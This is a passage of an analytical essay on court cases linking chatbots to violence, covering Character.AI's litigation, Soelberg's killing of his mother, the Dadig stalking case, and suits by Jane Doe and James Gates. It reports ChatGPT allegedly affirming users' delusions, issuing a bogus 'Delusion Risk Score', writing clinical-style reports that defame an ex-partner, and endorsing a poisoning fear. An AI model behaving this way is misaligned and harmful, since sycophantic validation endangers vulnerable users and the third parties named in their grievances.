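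The defendants had compared their characters to media that the First Amendment already protects, including video games. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Conway noted that humans speak to players through video game characters, but she wasn't convinced that chatbots communicate similarly. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She wasn't prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage," but the Free Speech Center reports that she let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

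The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks this is plainly wrong because words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief that the output lacks human intent and shouldn't count as speech. Goldman's question is more useful for J.F.'s case because nobody chose the line about the headline the way a novelist chooses a murderer's lines. A user may have filled in the character's form, and the company trained the model, but neither wrote the reply.

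Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because makers of defective products can be liable for the harm they cause. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated it as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Under that distinction, a failure to check users' ages counts as a defect, while the reply about killing parents, taken alone, looks like an expression.

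Sycophancy is harder to classify as design or content. It looks like a design feature because developers can increase or reduce it through training, but it appears only in what the chatbot writes. Goldman argues that the distinction fails because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and he has a point about sycophancy. A plaintiff might answer that the defect is a tendency measured across thousands of conversations, not the content of any single reply. Conway didn't settle this question, and her ruling didn't bind the court in Texas.

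### Arbitration and settlement

A.F. told the Senate that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, a private alternative to court, under a contract J.F. had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company then refused to take part in the arbitration and made J.F. give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution. A spokesperson denied to Ars Technica that the company had pushed for a $100 maximum, according to an excerpt on Slashdot.

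On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that the defendants had agreed in principle to settle lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Law360 lists the settlement under A.F.'s case number. Dawn reported that the terms were undisclosed and the agreements still had to be finalized and approved by the courts. About a week later, according to ABC17 News, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, said jointly that they would keep working together on youth safety.

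A settlement doesn't show whether the allegations are true, because companies settle weak claims to avoid expense and publicity, and families settle strong ones to avoid years of litigation. No court decided whether Character.AI was defective or whether its replies contributed to J.F.'s attacks on his mother. The case never went to trial, so no jury saw the rest of his conversations. Because Garcia settled, Conway would probably never return to the question of speech with a full factual record.

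### Character.AI's changes for minors

Character.AI had raised its age rating to 17 and up by July 2024. After Garcia sued, it introduced other safety measures, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention hotline. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Australia's eSafety Commissioner says the ban took effect on November 25 and describes a two-hour daily limit for teenagers on the app, the same amount of time J.F.'s parents had allowed him.

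The ban depends on identifying minors, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would do so. The 11-year-old in the Texas suit had presumably registered as someone older. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that some children might harm themselves when the ban ended their chats. J.F.'s reaction when his mother took his phone suggests that the concern was reasonable. The company said it was phasing in the change and offering mental health resources.

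An age limit also does not change how the chatbot talks with adults. Chail was 19 when he told Sarai he planned to kill the Queen, so the same rule at Replika would not have prevented that conversation.

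## ChatGPT and a son's delusions about his mother in Greenwich (2025)

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed that people were conspiring against him. Because of his age, an age limit would not have kept him from using a chatbot. Both estates have sued OpenAI, and most of the ChatGPT replies quoted in the press come from their complaints.

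### What police found and what Soelberg posted

Police said Soelberg beat and strangled his mother in the home they shared (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, Associated Press, 2025). Officials ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide, according to the American Bazaar. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* dates the deaths to August 3 and reports that police found the bodies two days later, when a neighbor asked for a welfare check. This probably explains why Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, gives the date as August 5. The published police account includes no motive, and no public evidence shows when Soelberg decided to kill her.

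Soelberg posted several hours of video on YouTube in which he scrolls through some of the chats. According to Collins and colleagues, the videos show ChatGPT assuring him that he isn't mentally ill, agreeing that there is a conspiracy against him and telling him that he has a divine mission. They also report that it affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. His family knew that he had become isolated and paranoid, but not how much he relied on the chatbot, according to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*. His son reportedly discovered the videos after the deaths.

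The videos have an advantage over the excerpts in the complaints because lawyers didn't select them, but Soelberg did. He believed he had a divine purpose, so he had little reason to film a reply telling him to see a doctor, if he ever got one.

Collins and colleagues found no specific conversation about Soelberg killing Adams or himself in the publicly available chats, so no published reply endorses violence against her. The headline of So (2025), *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft*, suggests otherwise, though the article notes that the videos contain no such discussion. Hagens Berman, a law firm representing one side, alleges on its website that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" Soelberg to kill his mother.

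Unpublished chats could still contain an endorsement. Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full chat history, and Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that lawyers for the son's estate were still seeking transcripts from the days before the killing. For now, the case differs from Chail's, in which the chatbot called an assassination wise, because the published replies to Soelberg are about what kind of person his mother was.

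### From a blinking printer to an enemy

The best-documented example involves a printer in Adams's home office. Soelberg noticed that it blinked whenever he walked by, and he upset Adams by turning it off. According to Legal Newsline, ChatGPT told him that the printer was watching him through "passive motion detection and behavior mapping." Engadget's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions that led to a woman's death* quotes another reply from the complaint filed by Adams's estate, in which ChatGPT described Adams as "knowingly protecting the device as a surveillance point." ChatGPT also implied that an outside force was controlling her.

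Soelberg had started with a suspicion about a blinking light. ChatGPT confirmed it and added a technical explanation, which made it sound as if an engineer had checked it. ChatGPT then portrayed Adams as a knowing participant. She had an obvious, innocent reason to be annoyed, because somebody had switched off her printer, but ChatGPT treated her annoyance as evidence against her. If she had then tried to persuade her son that the printer was harmless, he could have taken that as further proof.

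The published excerpts leave out much of what Soelberg typed, so he may have been the first to suggest that Adams was protecting the device. That would reduce ChatGPT's contribution but would not excuse its reply. ChatGPT's only information about Adams came from a frightened man's descriptions, yet it made claims to him about what she knew and intended.

It was Soelberg who first said he believed that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him with psychedelic drugs through his car's vents. According to his mother's estate, ChatGPT recast this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. Adams, earlier described as guarding a printer, was now described as taking part in a plot to kill her son. Legal Newsline reports that the conversations turned to her in July, so this happened at most about five weeks before her death.

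The mother's estate alleges that Soelberg came to believe that receipts, shipping delays and cell towers needed to be "decoded" by ChatGPT, and that it told him the names on soda cans were threats. Receipts are so common that they could keep giving him new material to interpret. Courthouse News also reports the estate's claim that ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on Soelberg's life and celebrated his escapes.

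Of the people ChatGPT allegedly identified as enemies, only Adams lived with Soelberg. The others included an Uber Eats driver, an AT&T employee, police officers and a woman he had dated.

In one of the quoted replies, ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was "100% right to be alarmed." This affirmed that the danger was real, though it sounds like sympathy for a feeling. ChatGPT could instead have offered an ordinary reason for a printer to blink and urged him to talk to a doctor.

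Telling someone that his mother is trying to kill him can also be dangerous even if the chatbot never approves of violence, because he may come to see attacking her as self-defense. The public evidence doesn't show whether Soelberg thought this way. The published replies about his mother contain no threats or plans, so a safeguard that checked only for those would have missed all of them.

### The report on his sanity

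Like Chail, Soelberg asked whether something was wrong with him. According to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, he asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation, and it produced a document that looked like a medical report. The document put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "near zero," and its last lines included "He believes he is being watched. He is."

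The score was worthless because ChatGPT had not examined Soelberg or spoken to anyone who knew him, and its evidence was his own account of the beliefs in question. A relative who urged him to see a psychiatrist would now be arguing against what looked to him like a clinical finding. It was bad enough that Sarai told Chail it did not think he was delusional, but a score in a report carries more authority.

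Lawyers for the son's estate claim that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and later began "independently suggesting delusions." One of his own messages supports this, if his description was accurate. In an exchange on Hagens Berman's website, Soelberg wrote that he "kept resisting" ChatGPT's repeated claims that he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. ChatGPT answered by calling him "my brother in the Light" and saying that he noticed what 998 people in a thousand would walk past.

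ChatGPT also told Soelberg that he had brought it to life. He and the chatbot professed love for each other, and his mother's estate alleges that he died hoping to rejoin it in an afterlife. Chail had also expected to rejoin his chatbot, Sarai, after death.

### Memory and the design of GPT-4o

Soelberg mainly used GPT-4o, and both estates argue that its design was defective. The son's estate emphasizes ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. A new conversation would otherwise let the model discuss the vents without assuming that Adams was a spy. If its notes described her as one, the conversation would start from that assumption, and the poisoning story would seem to fit.

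This account is plausible, but the published excerpts don't show what ChatGPT had stored about Adams. One very long conversation could have had the same effect without the memory feature, or Soelberg could have retold the story each time. OpenAI's records could show which of these happened.

The mother's estate also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately" made GPT-4o, released in May 2024, emotional and sycophantic, and instructed it not to challenge false premises and to keep talking even when a conversation involved "imminent real-world harm." It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overrode the safety team's objections. The estate also claims that Microsoft approved the release knowing that testing had been cut short.

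The alleged instruction about false premises matters most here, because "my mother's printer is spying on me" is a false premise. If OpenAI's internal documents confirm the instruction, the company will find it hard to call the printer replies an unforeseeable malfunction. The claim about rushed testing is less directly relevant, because Soelberg talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours from early 2025 on, and a few months of ordinary testing could miss a problem that takes that long to develop, just as a week could. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o after its release, including in an April 2025 update that it soon withdrew for being too flattering.

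Imitation is another possible explanation, besides sycophancy. Soelberg's messages were full of scripture and conspiracy theories, and ChatGPT may have picked up much of its mystical language from them. This wouldn't help OpenAI much, since a product that imitates its user's delusions is also dangerous to the people in those delusions.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, four days after the deaths. Collins and colleagues report that some of the changes were meant to reduce sycophancy because of concerns about vulnerable users. After users complained, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within two days, according to Engadget. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Companies improve products for many reasons, so these changes are not an admission about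 Soelberg.

### The companies' answers

In a statement on the lawsuit from the mother's estate, OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, but did not address the allegations. It said it was training ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations down and point people to real-world support. It also listed parental controls, wider access to crisis hotlines and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models.

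These measures are mostly for users in distress who might accept help. Soelberg thought he was sane and under attack, and parental controls don't apply to a 56-year-old. The statement also didn't cover what ChatGPT should do when a user describes a relative as an enemy. Better recognition of delusions would help indirectly, by making the chatbot less likely to agree.

The Associated Press reported only that Microsoft did not immediately respond to reporters, but So, citing that report, wrote that the company had declined to comment.

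### Whether chatbots cause delusions or worsen them

Soelberg's decline began before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. His estate's lawyers trace it to 2018, when he and his wife divorced and he showed signs of dangerous drinking and suicidal behavior. But the public accounts don't give a diagnosis or say when he first had delusions, so his beliefs about his mother could have formed before or during his heavy use of the chatbot.

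Lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs made a stronger, more general claim in a November 2025 memorandum, included in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users." Some of their clients say they had no earlier mental health problems. If medical records confirmed this, it would count against the view that chatbots only affect people who are already ill. It would not rule out other causes, because every first episode of psychosis happens to someone who hasn't had one before.

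The memorandum proposes that chatbots aggravate "aberrant salience," a tendency to find special significance in neutral events, which psychiatrists associate with psychosis. Soelberg's reaction to a blinking printer fits the description well. But the research cited for this point is a 2021 review of brain-imaging studies in schizophrenia, published before ChatGPT existed. It can support the idea that people at risk of psychosis see meaning in neutral things, but not the claim that a chatbot makes the tendency worse.

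The son's estate argues that ChatGPT aggravated an existing illness. Its lawyers say it reflected his instability back at him "but with greater authority." This agrees with the cognitive models of psychosis that Moore and colleagues cite, in which uncritical agreement helps a delusion form. The memorandum adds that chatbots miss opportunities to help when a user briefly doubts his own beliefs. Soelberg's request for an evaluation looks like such an opportunity, but ChatGPT declared him sane. A reply that took his doubt seriously would not have done that, though it might not have persuaded him.

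A skeptic could answer that the son's delusions just happened to show up in his chats. People believed that relatives were spying on them or poisoning them long before chatbots existed, and an ill man who chats for hours a day will leave hours of delusional chats whether or not the replies affect him. Nobody blames Chail's car radio for his delusions, though he thought he heard voices in its static.

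Unlike a radio, ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's suspicions about his mother, elaborated on them and apparently introduced some new ideas. This probably made his delusions worse, although how much worse is unknown. He might have come to believe in the poisoning without ChatGPT, or with much less encouragement from it.

The full logs would help settle this. If Soelberg raised the printer as a question and treated it as fact only after ChatGPT confirmed it, that would suggest ChatGPT worsened his delusions. If he was already certain and ignored replies that disagreed, the skeptic's view would be more plausible. His medical records would also matter, especially any describing his beliefs before 2025. For chatbots in general, the evidence would have to include people who use them heavily without becoming delusional. Lawsuits and Moore and colleagues' sample of harmed users cannot represent this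 group.

### One lawsuit for the mother and one for the son

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued on December 11, 2025. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, filed a separate suit on December 29. Both suits accuse OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product, failing to warn about its dangers, and violating California's unfair competition law. Both also include wrongful death claims and survival actions (claims the dead person could have brought if alive). The suits differ mainly in which death they focus on, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

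| | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Court | California Superior Court, San Francisco | Federal court, Northern District of California |
| Defendants | OpenAI companies, Altman, Microsoft, unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI companies, Altman, unnamed employees and investors |
| Death at the center of the case | Her killing | His suicide |
| Person said to have been harmed | A third party who never used ChatGPT | The user |

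Soelberg's estate can claim without contradiction that he, like Adams, was a victim of ChatGPT, even though he killed her. If ChatGPT worsened his delusions, it harmed him first, and Adams died as a result. How much blame Soelberg bears depends on his state of mind, which no court has examined.

The estates face different difficulties. Adams did nothing to expose herself to ChatGPT, but her estate has to connect OpenAI to a killing by another person. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's act broke the chain of responsibility. Soelberg's estate has a more direct link to the product because he used it himself, but it must account for his long history of illness and his own choices.

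An on-screen warning that ChatGPT may reinforce false beliefs could have reached Soelberg, though he might well have dismissed it, but it could not have reached his mother. According to her estate, she had no idea that ChatGPT was telling her son she was a threat. Only a change in ChatGPT's replies, or some way of alerting people outside the conversation, could have protected her.

Richard Seeborg, the judge in the federal case, drew a similar distinction in an April 2026 ruling quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He wrote that a failure to warn depends on what the defendants knew about a risk, and that the risk of Soelberg being violent toward himself may not be the same as the risk to Adams. OpenAI could therefore be liable for one death but not the other.

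### Whether Adams's case was the first

Adams's estate said its suit was the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). That claim is too broad, because a year earlier the Texas suit against Character.AI had described J.F. punching, kicking and biting his mother after his chats with the company's characters. She sued over what the app had done to her son, but he had also hurt her, a third party.

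Collins and colleagues make the narrower claim that it was the first wrongful death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. This appears to be correct, since J.F.'s mother survived in the Texas case and Megan Garcia's earlier suit concerned her son's suicide. An article by So repeats the claim but credits the Associated Press, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Where the two suits stand

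On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve California lawsuits over ChatGPT, including the one for Adams. Coordination lets a single judge manage similar cases from different courts. OpenAI supported the request, and First County Bank opposed it. Murphy put all twelve cases on hold until a judge was appointed to oversee them, but told the parties to keep discussing unresolved requests for evidence. California's Judicial Council then placed the cases in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*.

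The original request covered eight suits by or for people who had used ChatGPT. Adams had not used it, so her estate will have to make an argument about bystanders in a proceeding that mostly concerns users. The estate may benefit from evidence that the other plaintiffs obtain about GPT-4o's design, which is relevant to every plaintiff.

OpenAI tried to stop the federal suit because of the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the company accused the plaintiffs of "forum shopping," or looking for the friendliest court, and of seeking to be paid twice for the same events. On April 13, Seeborg refused to stop the suit because he doubted that a decision about Adams's death would resolve the claims about Soelberg's. Hagens Berman's website lists this as a denied motion to dismiss, but Seeborg decided only that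 the federal court should not step aside and did not judge the strength of the case.

By November 2026, neither suit had produced a reported finding on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. That month, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Hagens Berman listed the federal suit, now before Judge William Orrick, as active.

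## ChatGPT in two stalking cases and an alleged poisoning (2025 and 2026)

Three cases reached American courts in 2025 and 2026 in which ChatGPT users had complained about a former girlfriend, a husband, or women who avoided them. An outsider would find these complaints much harder to judge than Soelberg's beliefs about the printer and the car vents, which were strange enough to suggest he was ill. In Pittsburgh, Brett Dadig pleaded guilty to stalking women. Prosecutors said he took advice from ChatGPT during the stalking. In California, an anonymous woman and James Gates each sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a partner or former partner harm them.

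### Brett Dadig and his "best friend"

Dadig, a 31-year-old from the borough of Whitehall, recorded a podcast about his search for a wife and considered himself an influencer. Between May and November 2025 he harassed 11 women in five states. Several of them worked at gyms. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) describes him turning up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, posting their photographs and locations, and trying to get them fired. He also talked about breaking women's jaws and burning down gyms. When gyms banned him or someone reported him to the police, he moved to another city. Two women obtained protection orders, and he violated both. Some of the women missed work or moved out of their homes, according to 404 Media.

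Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend." When he asked about his future wife, it told him that she would be fit and that he might meet her at a gym, TribLive reported. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* adds that the chatbot encouraged him to visit more gyms and to keep his podcast going despite the "haters." Dadig also said ChatGPT had told him that God's plan was for him to build a platform and stand out, according to CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer indicted for stalking and harassing 11 women*.

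Most single men who like exercise could follow the advice about gyms without hurting anyone. It was dangerous to give Dadig because he found many of the women he harassed at gyms. If he had told ChatGPT about the bans or the protection orders, it should have advised him to stay away. If he had presented himself only as a lonely man who liked fitness, it had little reason to be suspicious. The published quotations don't show which he did.

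The encouragement about "haters" is harder to defend, at least if ChatGPT knew what was on the podcast. Dadig used the show to insult and threaten women, so his critics had good reason to object. The word "haters" implies that they were merely hostile or envious, and he could have applied it to a woman who wanted her address taken down.

None of the published replies approves of a threat or of following anyone. Prosecutors wrote that Dadig "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior," which is a claim about how he understood the replies. Futurism's *Partner In Crime* reports that he discussed ChatGPT on his podcast, so some of the evidence is his own retelling. The line about God's plan is especially doubtful because Dadig also called himself "God's assassin" and may have added the religious meaning himself.

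### What Dadig's conviction established

TribLive pointed out in an editorial, written before Dadig had offered any defense, that prosecutors were the ones who brought up ChatGPT. This makes the allegation somewhat more credible, since prosecutors have no interest in giving a defendant an excuse. But they didn't have to prove that ChatGPT had influenced him, because the charges didn't depend on it.

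Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on March 19, 2026, so there was no trial. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the crimes charged, but not every detail in the indictment. ChatGPT's part in the case is still an allegation, because the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) attributes Dadig's reliance on a chatbot to the indictment and doesn't list it among the facts presented to the court with the plea.

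His lawyer, Christopher Capozzi, told the court that Dadig had been severely mentally ill. TribLive reported that doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder and that he was hospitalized three times in the fall of 2025. Capozzi said Dadig was depressed for much of 2024 and manic in 2025, when he traveled compulsively and had grandiose thoughts. Mania could explain much of his behavior without ChatGPT. It could also have made ChatGPT's encouragement more harmful, because a manic man who already thinks he has a great destiny is likely to take praise as confirmation.

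Judge Marilyn Horan sentenced him to 46 months in prison and three years of supervised release, the Justice Department announced on October 21, 2026 (CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer sentenced to nearly 4 years in prison*). She called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable," according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The sentence is exactly in the middle of the guideline range of 41 to 51 months that TribLive had reported. So there is no obvious sign that Horan shortened his sentence because of ChatGPT, although she could have taken it into account and still stayed within the range. OpenAI was not a defendant, and FindLaw notes that prosecutors did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

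### Clinical-style reports about a former girlfriend

On April 9, 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and wrote him clinical-style reports that portrayed her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous. She says he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

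If ChatGPT had only agreed with him in a private chat, nobody else would have read it, but a report can be sent to anyone. Its format also makes it more persuasive than an email from him calling his ex crazy, which Doe's clients would probably have discounted. A real psychological assessment is based on interviews and tests, so readers who see the format may assume that a professional examined the person. Doe's clients couldn't see the prompts or know that the report was based on a resentful man's account.

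The reports could hurt Doe even if no one believed them. A client who felt slightly uneasy might hire someone else and never say why. Doe would have to find out who had received the reports and deny the accusation to each person, which could spread it further. Her lawyers say GPT-4o let him produce "lengthy, authoritative-seeming documents at a volume and speed" he couldn't otherwise have managed, and they call the result "qualitatively different from ordinary harassment."

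That last claim is only partly convincing, because stalkers also spread false reports without AI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Maryland, a man named Leidel falsely accused a victim's new partner of abusing children and repeatedly emailed the partner's supervisors to get him fired. ChatGPT makes such campaigns faster and more polished. A bigger difference is that the harasser may believe the document. Someone who forges a psychiatrist's letter knows it is fake, but Doe's ex-boyfriend could ask ChatGPT for an assessment and mistake the answer for an independent opinion. The reports may have strengthened his beliefs about her before he sent them to anyone, much as the "Delusion Risk Score" gave Soelberg apparent proof of his sanity.

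Such a report affirms the user's grievance and also gives practical help, because the user needs the document itself to carry out the harassment. Like the published replies about Soelberg's mother, it need not contain a threat.

Doe wants the court to stop ChatGPT from generating and spreading "diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable individuals." Depending on how a judge worded it, such a ban could affect many harmless requests. A daughter may want to know whether her father's forgetfulness could be dementia, and a woman may want to understand why her boyfriend checks her phone. ChatGPT could discuss what these behaviors might mean without writing a formal assessment of a person nobody has examined. This limit would help Doe and still give most other users what they need. A user could still ask about an unnamed woman and add her name afterward, but he would have to write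 the fake report himself.

### The warnings in Doe's case

Doe alleges that OpenAI had several reasons to know that her ex-boyfriend was dangerous. The company had deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A human safety team reviewed the account the next day. According to the suit, the material included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named people he was targeting, but the team restored his access.

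Doe also sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. She says the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up or restrict the account. Police later arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. When she sued, he was about to be released, and she feared he would go back to using ChatGPT.

OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts." The rest of its statement closely followed its response to the suit over Adams's death, with no explanation of why the safety team had restored the account. The reviewers may have considered only whether the weapons flag was correct, decided that it wasn't, and missed the danger to the people he had named. If Doe's account is accurate, OpenAI's review process failed as well as the model, whether or not the company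 should also have contacted the police.

### James Gates's suit over an alleged poisoning

James Gates, a cybersecurity professional in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on November 5, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to poison him. She was a pediatric occupational therapist, and he had recommended ChatGPT to her when she returned to work in February 2025, according to *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him* (Quinn, 2026). She used it for work and her children's activities, and later for advice about the marriage.

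According to the suit, ChatGPT fed her "increasing mistrust and delusions" that her husband was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing (Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026)). Berg (2026) reports that she also came to believe he was abusive. Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him* (2026) reports that the chatbot referred to his "narcissistic, manipulative personality." If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT judged his character based only on his wife's complaints during a marital crisis.

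James's lawyers say that the conversations then moved from complaints to "concrete planning." He was violently ill for about three days in July 2025. In September he found a handwritten plan, which the suit says included reminders to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT. "She didn't act alone," he said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* (2026).

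No court has found that Cheryl poisoned her husband. Police arrested her in October 2025, first for stalking him and damaging property and then for attempted murder, among other charges. CBS News reported that court documents from that time already mentioned her use of ChatGPT, so that claim predates the lawsuit. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. According to Quinn's article, an AI-assisted summary of a USA Today report, prosecutors lacked physical evidence but referred to "extensive research and planning." Attack of the Fanboy reported that no charges were pending when James sued. Cheryl's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so her side is missing from this account.

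James could still win, because a civil plaintiff generally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. But he will probably have to show that his wife harmed him and that ChatGPT contributed, and the lack of physical evidence could make the harm harder to prove. Although James survived, the headline of Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls this the tenth homicide that ChatGPT is accused of abetting.

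OpenAI said that safety was "a top priority," that it had banned Cheryl and that it had given investigators information about the case. It did not respond to the specific allegations or say whether it banned her before or after the police acted.

### A real fear or a cover story

According to the suit, Cheryl presented her questions about poison as self-protection, telling ChatGPT she was afraid her husband would poison her. It replied that her fears were "completely justified" and that she was thinking exactly as she needed to "in order to protect" herself. When she asked about an autopsy, it told her she was "asking it for exactly the right reason."

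If she really was afraid, ChatGPT confirmed a serious accusation against her husband that it couldn't check, which may have made her more willing to hurt him. This would resemble Soelberg's case, in which the estates allege that ChatGPT made his suspicion about his mother seem like a fact.

She may also have invented the fear to get answers. ChatGPT's agreement would then have had little effect on her beliefs, because she knew the story was false. Its mistake would be accepting a cover story and giving her practical help. A less flattering chatbot could make the same mistake if it answered without questioning her purpose.

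James's lawyers emphasize the first explanation when they accuse ChatGPT of "affirming her worst unfounded fears" and inventing new ones, but their description of her questions also fits the second. Both could be partly true, since people can exaggerate a fear they partly believe. The full logs would help, especially if they showed whether she expressed the fear before she first asked about poison. Messages to friends could show whether she had told anyone else about it.

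Her alleged reminder to delete the chats doesn't settle the question. People who hide a plan usually understand how others would see it, but a woman who is afraid of her husband also has good reason to hide what she has been reading and writing. By contrast, Chail sent his sister and others a video announcing his plan, and Soelberg posted his conversations on YouTube.

The main public evidence that Cheryl's fears were "unfounded" is the word of her husband, who is seeking damages. Nothing published contradicts him, but readers of his complaint, like ChatGPT, have heard from only one spouse about the other.

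### Users with no reported psychosis

"My wife didn't fit the mold of a 'vulnerable' user," James said, "but she was vulnerable nonetheless." His lawyers call her beliefs delusions, which suggests illness, but none of the reports mentions a diagnosis. Fears about spying and money are common in a bitter divorce. Such fears can be mistaken without being clinically delusional, and sometimes they are correct.

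Of the three users, only Gates had no reported mental illness or history of delusions before the lawsuits described her. Dadig's lawyer said he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and Doe attributes her ex-boyfriend's behavior partly to delusions. The argument that validation can push a mentally healthy person toward violence therefore depends heavily on Gates's case, in which nobody has proved that any violence took place. Experiments on ordinary quarrels offer better evidence that agreement affects healthy people, but they don't show that it leads them to attack anyone.

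A user can also want to hurt someone without any false belief. A spouse might expect to keep the house or the children if the other one died. A stalker may enjoy the control he has over a woman, and a rejected boyfriend may want revenge. Reality-testing could help someone with a delusion, but it would do little for these users because they haven't misunderstood the situation.

ChatGPT's approval could act as permission for such a user, rather than as evidence. Most people who consider doing something terrible also have reasons not to, such as guilt, fear of prison or concern for their children. Calling the plan self-defense weakens the guilt, and advice on avoiding detection weakens the fear. The chatbot should therefore refuse to help and argue against the act, even if the user sounds calm and rational. A safeguard that detects only signs of psychosis or distress would miss these users,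 who also have a strong reason to hide their purpose.

### What a chatbot can do with one side of the story

ChatGPT normally has only what the user types. A friend who hears about an abusive husband may know him or have seen the bruises, and a couples therapist can ask him questions. ChatGPT can look for inconsistencies in the user's account, but these are weak evidence of lying, because frightened people often forget details or tell events out of order, and a careful liar may be more consistent.

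Official documents aren't conclusive either. Richard Roe, who harassed a Maryland woman he had met through a dating app, made calls to himself and filed police reports to make himself look like a victim too, according to CBS News' *New York man sentenced to 5 years probation for cyberstalking 6 people*. Roe didn't use a chatbot, as far as the article shows. If he had uploaded one of those police reports to ChatGPT, the document would have looked like independent support for his story, although he was its only source.

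A chatbot can often avoid having to decide who is telling the truth by choosing help that is useful to a real victim but mostly useless to someone making up the abuse. The table gives some invented examples.

| What the user wants | Help that remains safe if the story is false | Help that could hurt someone if the story is false |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether her husband is making her ill | Advice to get medical care and tell the doctor about her suspicion | An explanation of how to poison someone unnoticed |
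| To leave him | A hotline, a lawyer and a plan for getting out | A way to track his movements |
| To document what he has done | A dated record of events in her own words | A clinical-style report calling him dangerous |
| To know whether his behavior is abuse | "If he did this, it is abuse, and you deserve protection." | "He is a narcissist and wants to destroy you." |

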